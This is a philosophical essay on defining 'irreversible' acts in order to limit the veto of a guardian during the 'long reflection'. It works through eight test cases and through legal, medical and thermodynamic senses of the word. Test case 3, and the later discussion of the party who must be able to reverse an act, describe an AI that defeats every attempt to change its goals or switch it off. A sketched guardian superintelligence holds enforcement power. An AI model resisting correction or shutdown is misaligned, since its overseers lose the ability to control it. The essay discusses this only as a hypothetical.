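# Defining irreversibility to limit a guardian's veto during a long reflection

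## The long reflection and a guardian that can only say no

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible actions while it works out its values and plans. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill gave the idea its best-known form, MacAskill in interviews from 2018 onwards and in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reduces the risks that could kill everyone or permanently ruin its prospects and keeps them low, which he calls existential security. In the second stage, the long reflection, it takes its time working out which future would be best. It commits itself only in the third, for instance by settling other stars.

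Nobody has fixed the length of the long reflection. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), collects estimates from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. In 2018 MacAskill pictured ten billion people working on the problem for 10,000 years. He defended the figure as a small share of humanity's future, comparing it to the time someone spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life. Most of life would go on meanwhile. Ord's model for the period is the Renaissance, several centuries of intellectual work in many fields, and he expects progress in most areas to continue.

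### Why postpone what nobody can undo

The case for postponement starts from the fact that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, a serious and gifted moral thinker who defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people who had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, people sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and people today might take factory farming. Once a society sees that a practice is bad, it can end the practice if it is still reversible, but otherwise the harm lasts as long as the consequences do.

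How large that loss could be depends on how far moral theories diverge when someone acts on them at scale. The same outcome can be very good under one theory and very bad under another. Suppose settlers fill a region of space with a trillion minds, each with a welfare level of 1. Under totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare, so the region is worth plus one trillion. Under a critical-level view, its value is the sum of how far each person's welfare lies above or below a threshold, so with the threshold at 2 the region is worth minus one trillion. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, or whether either is. Defenders of the long reflection think a delay of some centuries is a small loss compared with a possible difference of that size.

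That conclusion needs a further premise, that people who hold back from large actions will reason their way to better answers than people who don't. A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* doubts this because any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, so a long chain that is never tested against the world is likely to end in error. The reader concludes that reflection should run alongside expansion. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a 2022 forum post, raises the related worry that limits on physical progress would damage the capacity for moral progress. Both objections are to broad restraint and have much less force against a restraint that stops a handful of acts and leaves experiment, trade and politics alone, which is one reason it matters so much how broadly "irreversible" is defined.

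Writing on the long reflection in 2025 and 2026 has shifted from imagining 10,000 years of unhurried debate to expecting many decisions in a short time. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) discusses one such decision, which is how to divide the resources outside the solar system. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use are there, and the way countries, companies or individuals divide them could shape the future for a very long time. To keep options open, MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement in space, either by treaty or by leading countries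 setting an example.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea, a society on track for a near-best future though people don't yet know what that future is. His provisional conditions for such a society include "preserving optionality", so that many futures remain possible, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that keep them possible. These conditions are in tension, because a structure that nobody can easily overturn closes off the option of replacing it, and any guardian of the long reflection would be such a structure.

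Others disagree about who should do the reflecting. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that people are too bad at philosophy and strategy, and too unaware of it, to build or oversee powerful AI, and that they need a long process of repair first. One commenter on Dai's post adds a reason for caution that applies however clever the reflecting party is. If people turned all matter, including their own bodies, into whatever substance feels the most pleasure, nobody would be left to discover that this was not what they had wanted.

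Ord answered Dai in the same discussion, giving the clearest statement so far of what he wants postponed. According to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he envisaged the long reflection taking place before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds. During it, humanity would delay any technology or choice that might pose an existential risk until it was sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. His examples are superintelligence and the spread of humanity through the galaxy, not ordinary new technology.

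### The guardian and its veto

Some of these acts need only one willing party. A treaty kept by 190 states does not stop a launch by one state that breaks it, or by a company or a wealthy individual. The long reflection therefore needs some form of enforcement, which is what its critics object to most strongly. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), quotes the writer Felix Stocker's view that the project would take radically different political structures, perhaps a global government. Hanson's own reason, excerpted in the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that preventing practically irreversible change for many centuries is "simply inconsistent with anything like our familiar world". Ord calls this an attack on a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed to ban all new technology. But Hanson objects to preventing *practically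 irreversible change*, and if that term covers most of what people do, a promise to block only irreversible acts would still allow a ban on most of what people do.

One response to the enforcement problem is to keep the enforcement and take away everything else. A guardian, in this sense, is a body, human or artificial, that protects the long reflection and can only block actions, never order them. Its mandate is the rule that fixes which actions it may block. A comment on the forum LessWrong, under *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, sketches a close relative: a single superintelligence that enforces hard boundaries, above all against the creation of rival superintelligences, and leaves people plenty of freedom inside them. The commenter names the long reflection as a comparison. (Ord's ordering makes trouble for that version, since on his account building a superintelligence is one of the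 acts to postpone; critics have pressed the wider objection that existential security itself takes irreversible decisions.)

There are three reasons to prefer a guardian that can only say no. First, it cannot issue orders, so it does less damage if its values are bad, because it cannot force humanity towards a future of its choosing. Second, people who disagree about which future is best can still agree on the guardian, because each of them keeps the chance of being proved right. Third, a mistaken refusal usually causes only a delay, which a later permission can end, whereas a mistaken permission may destroy what the guardian was meant to protect. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because delay can also cause permanent losses, but it still explains why a veto attracts people who would never accept a world government.

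Ord thinks that trying to formalise the long reflection could make it more likely to get stuck, and he points out that three thousand years of moral progress happened without any formal structure. In *The Precipice* he also considers milder devices than a flat prohibition, such as a delay before a choice becomes available or a large supermajority requirement. A guardian could use either, but the question of which acts trigger it would remain.

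That question matters even though the guardian can only say no, because a wide enough veto becomes a power to command. If a government can meet its energy needs in three ways and the guardian may block any two of them, the guardian can choose the third by blocking the others. If it may block everything a government does, it can keep the harvest from market until parliament passes the law it prefers, without ever issuing an order. The veto-only form keeps the guardian out of power only where people have several acceptable courses that it may not block. Whether they do depends on the mandate, and if the mandate is to block irreversible acts, it depends on what "irreversible" means. Too wide a definition would let the guardian rule the world by refusal, and too narrow a definition would leave it unable to stop the probes from leaving.

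### Two wordings of the mandate

Discussions of the long reflection contain two different rules that a guardian might be given. In an EA Forum post dated 24 July 2023, Yannick Muehlhaeuser defined the long reflection as a period in which humanity tries to "minimize the number of irreversible actions" while it reflects on morality and plans its future. A reader of Ord, answering a question on the same forum, wrote that the period requires stopping people from doing things that might, for all anyone yet knows, prove to be major, irreversible mistakes. This second rule allows minor acts and acts that people are already very confident are good.

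Muehlhaeuser was describing a period, not drafting a law, and his post goes on to separate truly irreversible changes from a much larger group that people could reverse at significant cost. Taken literally as a mandate, though, his wording is flawed because it depends on how actions are counted. Felling 10,000 old trees is one action if the action is "building the road" and 10,000 if each tree is an action, while a probe launch is one. A guardian that minimises the number would therefore have good reason to focus on trees rather than probes. Minimising a total also doesn't settle whether a particular act may go ahead, because that depends on how many others there are. The wording does have one great merit, which is that the guardian needs to know what people can and cannot undo but doesn't need to judge whether an act is good.

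The second wording avoids the counting but loses that merit. "Major" exempts ordinary life from the veto, and "mistake" exempts irreversible acts that everyone welcomes, such as the eradication of a disease. But an act is a mistake only by some standard, and humanity is supposed to be working out that standard during the long reflection. The loss of an obscure beetle species is a mistake if species have value in themselves, but probably not if only the experiences of sentient creatures count and nothing sentient suffers from the loss. A guardian with this mandate therefore cannot decide whether to prevent the loss without taking a position in ethics.

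A defender can reply that the guardian doesn't have to decide whether the act is a mistake, only whether there is reasonable doubt. That lowers the demand without removing it. Write *wᵢ* for the weight that the guardian gives to moral view *i*, and let the guardian block a major irreversible act *a* whenever

Σ *wᵢ* (over the views on which *a* is a mistake) > θ

where θ is the amount of doubt that justifies a refusal. Set θ at 0.05. If the views on which species matter in themselves have a combined weight of 0.3, the guardian saves the beetle, and if their combined weight is 0.02, it does not. All the work happens in the weights, and to weigh moral views against each other is to do part of the reflecting. Suppose, to avoid that, the guardian gives every view that anybody sincerely holds enough weight to pass θ. Then somebody's view condemns nearly any act, the condition is always met, and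 "mistake" drops out of the rule. What remains is a ban on major irreversible acts. A popular vote could set the weights instead, which would take the judgement away from the guardian. It would also mean that a vote held before the reflection had decided what the reflection was for.

Ord's phrasing has the same feature in a milder form. He wants humanity to be sufficiently confident of the broad shape of its aims before each act that could plausibly lock in (fix for a very long time) substantial aspects of its future. "Substantial" needs a measure. So does "existential" in his reply to Dai, since an existential catastrophe in this literature is one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, and judging potential requires a view of what it is potential for. A guardian could partly measure size in factual terms, by how many people an act affects, over how large a region, and for how long.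 The natural compromise is to keep "major" in that factual sense, drop "mistake", and rely on "irreversible" to set the remaining limits on the veto.

### What a definition has to do

A definition fit for that purpose must meet four requirements. First, it must cover the acts that matter, including at least Ord's two examples, superintelligence and the settlement of the galaxy. A definition that omitted either would leave the long reflection unprotected.

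The guardian's mandate must also leave ordinary life alone. People use things up, have children, sell family houses and say things they cannot take back, and Hanson's objection defeats any mandate that applies to such acts. This requirement and the one for coverage are each easy to meet alone, but meeting one makes the other harder to meet.

Different judges must apply the definition of irreversibility in the same way. Otherwise the guardian's power depends on who sits on it, and outsiders can't tell an honest refusal from an abuse. One can measure this consistency by giving separate panels the same file on a proposed act and counting how often their verdicts match.

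The definition must also not require the guardian to settle the values under reflection. It meets this demand if two judges who agree on all the facts but disagree about ethics reach the same verdict. Ten judges who share a religion might agree on every file by consulting its doctrine, which would satisfy the previous demand, for agreement between judges, but not this one. Other judges might disagree about a forest only because they disagree about how fast forests regrow. Their definition would be neutral between values but still too loose to limit the guardian.

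If the definition of irreversibility measures something that comes in degrees, somebody has to draw a line, because the guardian must still say yes or no. The line can be at a natural break or a conventional threshold. A natural break is a gap or jump in the thing measured, such as the freezing point of water (0 °C at ordinary pressure), where the placement of the line isn't arbitrary. A conventional threshold is a chosen point on a continuous scale, such as the age of majority. A person's judgement doesn't change suddenly at eighteen, but the law needs a fixed age.

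Suppose undoing five acts takes 2, 3, 5, 900,000 and 1,000,000 units of effort. Drawing the line for irreversibility at 10 or at 500,000 sorts them identically, so two judges who disagree about where the line belongs still agree on every act. If the figures are instead 2, 9, 40, 200 and 900, every possible line has an act not far to either side of it, and a modest shift changes a verdict.

Neither a conventional threshold nor a natural break is automatically a bright line, which is a test that sorts actions into two classes and that different judges would apply alike. The age of majority is conventional and bright, because birth certificates are easy to read. A natural break may be real but hard to observe, in which case judges will disagree about which side of it an act falls on. It may also come in the wrong place, between acts that nobody worries about. People choose conventional thresholds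 and can move them, and each party with an act just beyond a threshold has an argument for moving it slightly. If a guardian is meant to last for centuries, these arguments will put constant pressure on the limits of its power, which may widen or narrow them.

### Eight test cases

The quickest way to find out what a definition of irreversibility would let a guardian block is to apply it to particular acts, since such definitions tend to sound convincing in the abstract. The eight acts below include some that defenders of the long reflection plainly want to stop, at least one that governments routinely carry out, and several where it isn't obvious how a good definition should classify them.

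1. Launching self-replicating interstellar probes. The probes travel to other stars at a large fraction of the speed of light and build copies of themselves from the matter they find there. Anyone who regrets the launch has to catch machines that have a head start and multiply on arrival.

2. Sending a radio message to other stars. A transmitter on Earth beams a strong signal, with information about humanity, towards nearby planetary systems. Nobody knows whether anyone is there to receive it.

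3. Handing control to an AI that nobody can correct. A government gives an AI system authority over its economy and armed forces, and the system is able to defeat every later attempt to change its goals or switch it off. On the day of the handover, most citizens think that its goals are excellent.

4. Publishing the design of a dangerous technology. A laboratory posts full instructions for a weapon that a small group could build. Thousands of people copy the file within hours, and for the moment none of them builds anything.

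5. Letting a species die out. A frog is down to its last breeding pond, and the authority that could pay for a rescue decides to spend the money elsewhere. A museum holds frozen tissue from several of the frogs.

6. Building a highway through an old forest. A transport ministry fells a strip of trees that are several centuries old and lays a road along it. A later government could tear up the asphalt in a season and replant, and the new trees would then need centuries to reach the same age.

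7. Adopting a constitutional clause that nobody may amend. A parliament passes a clause together with a provision that forbids any future parliament to change or repeal either of them. No physical obstacle prevents a later generation from ignoring both.

8. Altering human motivation in everyone. A worldwide programme uses a biological technique to change what people want, so that, say, nobody cares about status any more. The same technique could restore the old motives, if anybody afterwards wished to have them back.

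Letting a species die out is an awkward case for a guardian that can only veto, however irreversibility is defined. The guardian can stop a developer from draining the frog's last pond. But if the pond is simply drying up and the authority does nothing, there is no act to veto, and the guardian cannot order anyone to dig another.

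## Irreversible for whom, by when and at what cost

A guardian that may block only irreversible acts must decide, from its first case on, which acts count as irreversible, and the ordinary meaning of the word is little help. Two short arguments, each with premises that many people would accept, lead to opposite conclusions. One is that every act is irreversible, which would let the guardian veto anything, and the other is that no act is, which would leave it without a veto.

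### Every act and no act

The argument that every act is irreversible starts from the passage of time. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, illustrates it with a man called Jones who plays tennis this afternoon when he could have worked. The afternoon is gone for good. Spelled out, the argument from time runs:

1. An act is reversible only if somebody can later make everything as it would have been without the act.
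2. Every act fills a stretch of time that could have held something else.
3. Nobody can go back and fill that stretch differently.
4. Therefore no act is reversible.

Larger acts are irreversible in the same sense as a game of tennis. Even where divorce is easy, a couple who divorce will always have been married for the years before. If a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, that land cannot be used for anything else that May, even if a later government removes the road. Waiting is also irreversible, because a five-year delay in drilling for oil in Alaska means that nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. By this standard, every veto by the guardian would be irreversible too.

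Sunstein thinks this sense of the word is unhelpful because any act is irreversible by definition if people describe it narrowly enough. No one can undo "building a road here this May", but a later government can stop "using this land as a road". A ministry seeking a permit would therefore choose the second description, and a guardian opposed to the road would choose the first.

The opposite argument appears in Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, where the two researchers set it beside the argument from time and refer to Humphrey (2001), in *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics*. This argument from resources has fewer steps:

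1. An act is irreversible only if nobody could ever undo its effects.
2. Given enough time, energy and resources, somebody could in principle undo any effect.
3. Therefore no act is irreversible.

The second premise is the weak point. Sunstein's own examples include air pollution that kills 200 people a year, and nobody can bring those people back. A defender can answer that "in principle" covers techniques not yet invented, and how far that answer goes depends on physics. But even if the premise has exceptions, the guardian has a problem. If people could undo *nearly* every effect in principle, the guardian's mandate would cover only a few odd cases. The interstellar probes might not be among them, since a large enough fleet of faster machines might one day catch them all.

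The two arguments don't contradict each other, because they rest on different unstated assumptions. The argument from time requires restoring the complete course of events, the strictest possible standard, so it makes no difference who does the restoring, how long they have or what they can spend. The argument from resources requires only that the effects go away, so a later state of the world that resembles the earlier one is enough. It also lets anyone who will ever live do the undoing, with unlimited time and money, and accepts any chance of success. A guardian free to switch between these readings could veto the acts it disliked and permit the rest, and give a respectable argument for each decision.

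### Five settings

A usable definition has to state what both arguments leave unstated. From here on, the schema is this:

> An act is irreversible relative to P, F, T, C and q if, after the act, party P cannot restore feature F within time T, at cost C or less, with probability q or more.

Let π be the highest probability with which P can restore F by any plan that takes no longer than T and costs no more than C. The act is irreversible when π < q. A longer horizon, a bigger budget or a more capable party can raise π but never lower it. Anyone who wants to widen the veto can therefore shorten the horizon, cut the budget, name a weaker party, require a higher probability, or pick a feature that is harder to restore. The schema also assumes that F was there before the act, or would have been there without it. These two baselines differ for things already in decline, such as the frog in its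 last pond.

Whether a loss counts as irreversible depends most on which feature has to be restored. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system", so a loss is reversed once something performs the old function again. He also recognises that people sometimes care about the thing itself as well as its function. In his account, how far a substitute will do depends on how much weight they give to strict identity and to function.

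Pols and Romijn make the same distinction using a pair of escargot tongs. If someone breaks your tongs and buys you new ones, you have different tongs, but they grip snails just as well. Nothing is replaceable if the standard is identity, and everything is if the standard is function, so this one example leads to both trivial conclusions again. Function is obviously the right standard for tongs, but not for some other things. The European Union's No Net Loss initiative allows people to destroy an ecosystem if they preserve or increase biodiversity somewhere else. Pols and Romijn object that this doesn't necessarily make up for the loss to the community that lived with the original ecosystem. For example, planting a new grove doesn't give people back a sacred one, much as the birth of one baby doesn't reverse the murder of another.

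The frog among the eight test cases shows how this affects a guardian. Suppose biologists could one day breed the frog again from the frozen tissue in the museum. The new frogs would eat the same insects in the same kind of pond, so someone who defines the species by its function would say it was back. Someone who values the unbroken line of descent would say the species had died out and people had made a copy. Two judges could therefore agree on every biological fact and still disagree about whether the loss was irreversible.

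Pols and Romijn's main proposal is that a change is always reversible or irreversible *for someone*, and that how reversible it is depends on the capacities, values and resources of the people it affects. Their example is a farming community whose fertile soil erodes quickly. For those farmers, the erosion is irreversible if they can't restore the soil within a human lifetime or so, even if someone with more money could, or if the damage will be brief on a geological timescale.

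The handover of power to an AI shows why a mandate must name the party, P, that has to be able to reverse an act. If P is "anyone at all", the handover is reversible, because the AI could return control to the government in an afternoon. It counts as irreversible only when P is the people who gave up control and may want it back. A mandate that left P open would therefore permit the handover, which is one of the two acts Ord most wants to postpone.

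The party's means can also change from one act to the next. Pols and Romijn point out that a community left with fewer resources by one harm finds other harms harder to reverse, even if those harms are no greater than before. Say a village has savings of 100 and faces two acts, each of which would cost 60 to undo. The village could reverse either act, but not both. The guardian therefore has to know whether the first act went ahead before it can judge the second.

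How long the party has to reverse an act is a separate choice. It corresponds to Verbruggen's first variable, the duration of the act's impacts. Nothing in nature determines the right horizon. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) report in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* that two influential studies of climate tipping points use a "political" horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

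The length of the long reflection is a natural horizon for its guardian, because if people can undo an act before the reflection ends, they will still have the option when the time comes to choose. But under this rule, the longer humanity plans to reflect, the fewer acts the guardian can block. Felling a forest of 400-year-old trees is irreversible if the reflection lasts 200 years, but a brief interruption if it lasts MacAskill's million years. In the second case, the rule does not protect the people who would live for centuries without the forest.

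The fourth setting is the undo cost that the mandate allows. In *Reversal Costs*, Mielniczuk and Pi (2016) formally model the cost of undoing a decision, which they regard as a neglected consideration in the background of all decision-making. Sunstein suspects that this cost replaces the yes-or-no question, since changes may differ only in how much they cost to reverse. Verbruggen adds that people can measure revoking costs only after they have settled what counts as an adequate substitute, so the feature must be settled before the cost. He also notes that the cost depends on time. If a laboratory posts its weapon design and deletes the file within a minute, undoing the publication costs almost nothing. An hour later, it has to track down thousands of copies.

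Some acts also continue after the decision that started them. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, therefore calls a technology reversible only if people can stop its further development and deployment and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. A highway meets the first condition because people can simply stop building it. With self-replicating probes, stopping them is most of the problem, so an estimate of undo cost that covered only the clean-up would be far too low.

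The definition includes a probability because judges have to decide before anyone has tried to undo the loss. If geneticists put the chance of reviving the frog within fifty years at 0.3, losing it is reversible at q = 0.2 and irreversible at q = 0.5. The estimate may be as contentious as the threshold. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when the available remedy is not enough, and adds in passing that outsiders may never be able to know whether it is enough. A dispute over whether a remedy is enough is a dispute about the feature. Where outsiders can't know, judges will estimate π differently, and agreeing on q will not make their verdicts match.

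Even so, irreversibility itself is a matter of degree. For Verbruggen, reversibility ranges from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, and irreversibility proper is the absolute end of the scale. Pols and Romijn likewise expect few changes to sit at either extreme, and Bergen concludes from his nuclear cases that irreversibility comes in degrees and depends on the context and the technology. The schema's cut-offs convert these degrees into a yes-or-no classification.

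Those cut-offs need not all be arbitrary. Pols and Romijn think the scale may contain tipping points at which a change suddenly becomes much harder to reverse. One comes when individuals can no longer repair the damage and their community has to step in. Another comes when the community lacks the time or resources and only a national government or an international organisation can help. These points could serve as natural cut-offs, but they depend on what each party can repair, so they move when that party becomes richer or poorer.

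### Thermodynamic, medical and economic senses

Engineers, doctors and accountants use the word "irreversible" every day without confusion, even though its meaning is unstable when it stands alone. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson 2007) helps explain why. It separates the thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and examines what kind of thing each applies to and whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. People in each field already agree on most of what the word leaves unstated, such as for whom, by when and at what cost.

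Manson's second question matters a good deal for a guardian that is meant to stay neutral between values. The thermodynamic sense looks purely descriptive. It applies to physical processes such as the cooling of a cup of tea, and two physicists with opposite moral views have no reason to classify the process differently. (They might for other reasons: Uffink, in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*, remarks that many authors in this field mean different things by the same terms.)

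The medical sense applies to changes in a living body, and it seems to include a value judgement. According to *The nature of diseases*, an irreversible illness is not followed by *restitutio ad integrum*, which means a return to the sound or whole condition. Whether a patient with a permanent scar has made that return depends on whether a scar counts against being sound. Doctors rarely argue about this because they agree on most of what health requires. A guardian judging changes to a civilisation has no such agreement to rely on.

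Sunstein explains that economists call an investment irreversible when it is a sunk cost, meaning money the investor cannot recover. Advertising is the standard example. Office equipment is partly irreversible, since it usually sells for much less than it cost, and a bank deposit is reversible. If a firm buys a lorry for 100,000 and can sell it for 60,000, then 40,000 of the purchase is irreversible. The resale price reflects what buyers want, but an accountant can record it without sharing their wants. This measure would suit a guardian well if everything had a resale price. An old forest has a price as timber, but if people value it for its age, somebody has to estimate what the age is worth, and that person's own views are likely to affect the figure.

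The same act can also be irreversible in one sense and reversible in another. The money a ministry spends on a roadbed is sunk from the first day, because nobody buys a used roadbed, but the land could be woodland again within a few years. Manson criticizes writers on sustainable development and on the precautionary principle (the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty about a serious threat is no reason to put off preventing it), who often invoke irreversibility. *A Conceptualisation of Irreversibility for Sustainable Development* (Jodoin, 2024) continues the discussion of how the field of sustainable development should understand the term.

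### One highway, seven verdicts

The highway through the old forest illustrates these settings well because the facts are easy to agree on. Suppose the trees were 400 years old, and removing the asphalt and replanting would cost 10 million and take two years. Spending more would not make the new trees grow faster. If there is a 0.8 chance in any given century that governments leave the replanted strip alone, the chance that it survives the four centuries it needs is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

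| Feature to restore | Party | Horizon | Cost limit | Probability required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees of any age | Government | 5 years | 20 million | 0.9 | Reversible |
| Trees of any age | Government | 5 years | 5 million | 0.9 | Irreversible |
| Trees of any age | Nearby village | 5 years | 20 million | 0.9 | Irreversible |
| 400-year-old trees | Government | 5 years | 20 million | 0.9 | Irreversible |
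| 400-year-old trees | Government | 500 years | 20 million | 0.3 | Reversible |
| 400-year-old trees | Government | 100 years | 20 million | 0.3 | Irreversible |
| 400-year-old trees | Government | 500 years | 20 million | 0.5 | Irreversible |

The second, third and fourth rows each differ from the first in one setting, and the last two rows each differ from the fifth in one. Changing any of the five settings can flip the verdict even when the facts stay the same. The village loses because it has no legal power over a state road, however much money it raises. The 0.41 that decides the bottom rows is a guess about what twenty or more generations of officials will do, and has nothing to do with forestry.

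### Is it enough to write the settings down?

One reply is that this relativity is harmless. Speed is also relative, to a road or to the sun, but speed limits still have meaning because everyone knows they refer to speed relative to the road. A mandate could likewise state its five settings at the top, so that different panels would answer the same question. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, similarly thinks that a sensible conception of irreversibility avoids the objection that all processes are irreversible and the notion is therefore empty.

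The reply succeeds against the two trivial arguments. It also leaves the guardian less freedom to choose whichever description suits it. A parliament can write a horizon, a cost limit and a probability into law as numbers, and it can name a party. The feature is harder to specify because it differs from act to act. It might be a frog, a file, a forest or the ability to switch something off. The mandate would need a general rule for finding the feature in cases its drafters never imagined, and each of the obvious rules fails.

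A rule that requires restoring the exact earlier state runs into the argument from time again. A rule that requires restoring the function leaves open which function, since the old forest supplied timber, stored carbon, housed owls and shaded a grave. A third rule, closer to Pols and Romijn, would protect whatever the affected people value. Its advantage is that the guardian could find out what they value by asking them, without having to agree. But people value different things. If one person's attachment is enough, every felling becomes irreversible, because some villager will want those very trees back. If it takes a majority, the guardian protects only what most people already value, and the long reflection exists largely because most people may be wrong about that.

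Writing down the settings also doesn't settle how much counts as one act. With a cost limit of 5 million, the highway in the table is irreversible, because removing it costs 10 million. If the ministry instead applies for five sections that would each cost 2 million to remove, every section counts as reversible. The guardian would need a rule for adding acts together, and the rule would have to cover projects by different applicants, as the example of the village with savings of 100 shows.

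Even when everyone accepts the settings and the arithmetic, the guardian still has to decide which irreversible losses matter. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, asks why people worry much more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about someone filling in a local pond, when the pond may be just as irreversible a loss. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but which nobody takes special precautions to keep. Spiekermann infers that explaining what is wrong with irreversible loss requires a substantial theory of what future generations will value, and he admits that nobody knows which conceptions of a good life they will choose. The long reflection is supposed to produce such a theory, so its guardian can't begin with one. A neutral mandate would measure "major" by area and headcount, which separates the reef from the pond but would undervalue a small cave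 that holds the oldest paintings in the world.

Whoever chooses the settings therefore decides much of what the guardian may do, and choosing the feature is partly a value judgment. One way to leave people less to choose is to call a change irreversible only if the laws of nature rule out restoring the feature, whoever tries, however long it takes and whatever it costs.

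## Physical definitions: what the laws of nature forbid undoing

A test based only on the laws of nature would keep a guardian from making ethical judgments. But Uffink distinguishes three meanings of "irreversible" in physics, and a guardian that adopted the wrong one could block either nothing or everything.

### Three meanings in physics

The first meaning concerns theories. Uffink's *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* (2001) imagines a censor who bans every film that shows a breach of some law of physics. If the censor's verdict never changes when the films run backwards, the law is time-symmetric. A process is irreversible in this sense only if the law rules out its reversal. The sun never rises in the west, but the mechanics of the planets would allow it. Classical mechanics would also allow the ash, smoke and heat of a burnt tree to re-form the tree if every particle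 reversed its motion. Uffink remarks that such theoretical possibilities are little comfort to people who want to be young again. A guardian using this meaning could block hardly anything, even changes that nobody could reverse in practice.

The German physicist Max Planck asked a more practical question, whether anyone can get the starting state back. The return may take any route, but anything used to bring it about must also end as it began. With *s* as the state of a thing and *Z* as the state of its surroundings, a process that turns (*s₁*, *Z₁*) into (*s₂*, *Z₂*) is reversible in Planck's sense if some process available in the real world turns (*s₂*, *Z₂*) back into (*s₁*, *Z₁*). Processes with friction fail this test. If someone drags a sledge across a yard, the ground gets slightly warmer. Dragging the sledge back warms the ground again, and no process can turn that warmth back into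 work without some other effect.

Chemists and physicists most often use a third meaning. They call a process reversible if it is so slow and gentle that the system always stays close to equilibrium, the state in which nothing changes. Uffink compares this to moving a cup of tea filled to the brim without spilling any. This meaning differs from Planck's. A weight bouncing on an ideal spring returns exactly to its start, though its motion is never slow in this sense. An electric charge can leak away very slowly through a high resistance and still be impossible to recover in full.

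### What an entropy mandate would block

Norton (2016) argues in *The impossible process* that no real process is reversible under the third meaning. If he is right, no act would be exempt from a guardian's veto on the ground that it is reversible in this sense. Heat flows only when temperatures differ, but a flow that could go equally well in either direction would need them to be equal. Textbooks usually try to avoid this problem by describing the process as "infinitely slow", but Norton replies that a process slowed infinitely at every stage never gets past any stage.

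Physicists calculate entropy from heat and temperature, and by the second law of thermodynamics it never falls in an isolated system. Suppose 1,000 joules of heat pass from a body at 301 kelvin to a body at 300 kelvin. The entropy created is 1000/300 − 1000/301, or about 0.011 joules per kelvin. If the temperature difference is only a tenth of a kelvin, the figure falls to about 0.0011, but the heat takes much longer to pass. With no difference, the figure would be zero, but no heat would flow. Norton concludes that "thermodynamically reversible process" is a label for a set of irreversible processes in which the entropy created can come as close to zero as anyone likes but never reaches it.

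At the scale of molecules, a process cannot even come close to being reversible. Random thermal motion can undo any step. In Norton's formula, the odds that a step stays completed are *e* raised to the power ΔS/*k*, where ΔS is the entropy created and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. For odds of about 20 to 1, the step must create 3*k* of entropy.

A guardian allowed to block any act that raises entropy could block any act at all, including boiling a kettle. The argument from time has the same result. Planck held that every process in nature raises total entropy, with reversible processes as the limiting case. Uffink objects that Planck's argument covers only fluids and that nobody has given a convincing derivation of the general claim. But this gap in the proof does not narrow the mandate, because everything people do involves friction and heat loss.

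If the mandate instead limited the amount of entropy an action could create, any limit low enough to forbid posting the weapon design in the fourth test case would also forbid boiling a litre of water. Heating the water from 20 °C takes about 335,000 joules, all of which ends up as warmth in the kitchen. If posting the design takes 50 joules of electricity, heating the water creates several thousand times more entropy.

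Entropy also doesn't track the losses that people care about. Pumping water back into a dried-out pond restores it for the ducks but raises the entropy of the surroundings, so the drying-out was irreversible in Planck's sense. Planck's full recovery also requires any helpers to return to their original states, but Uffink points out that thermodynamics can't represent the states of arbitrary helpers, such as living beings, and so can't determine when they have returned to them.

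### What no possible agent could undo

A more promising definition drops entropy but still relies on what nature forbids. On this strict test, an act is irreversible if no possible agent could ever restore the feature it destroyed. Uffink distinguishes three senses of "possible": what a theory allows, what is available in the actual world, and what is available to human beings. The strict test uses the first, applied to the world as the act leaves it. An agent with a machine that nobody has invented yet therefore counts, as long as the machine would break no law of physics.

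Under a physical definition, only one of the five settings, the feature, remains to be chosen. Party, horizon and cost no longer matter, and the act is irreversible only if the chance of restoration is exactly zero.

The second law by itself doesn't meet the strict requirement that the chance of reversal be exactly zero. By Norton's formula, the chance that random motion undoes an ordinary spill of heat is extremely small but above zero. Relativity, by contrast, rules out entirely that anything could carry matter or information faster than light.

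A radio signal travels at that speed. If a transmitter on Earth sends a message at noon, anything that leaves a second later will always be at least a light-second behind it. Nothing sent later can overtake the message, absorb it or warn the recipients before it arrives. A later signal could ask them to disregard the message, but only after they had received it. Losses of reach like this are also permanent, because the places and times that a signal can reach from a later moment lie inside those it could have reached from an earlier one. Uffink notes that modern versions of thermodynamics have the same nested structure, but for the states accessible from a given state rather than the events reachable from a given event.

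### The probe and its pursuer

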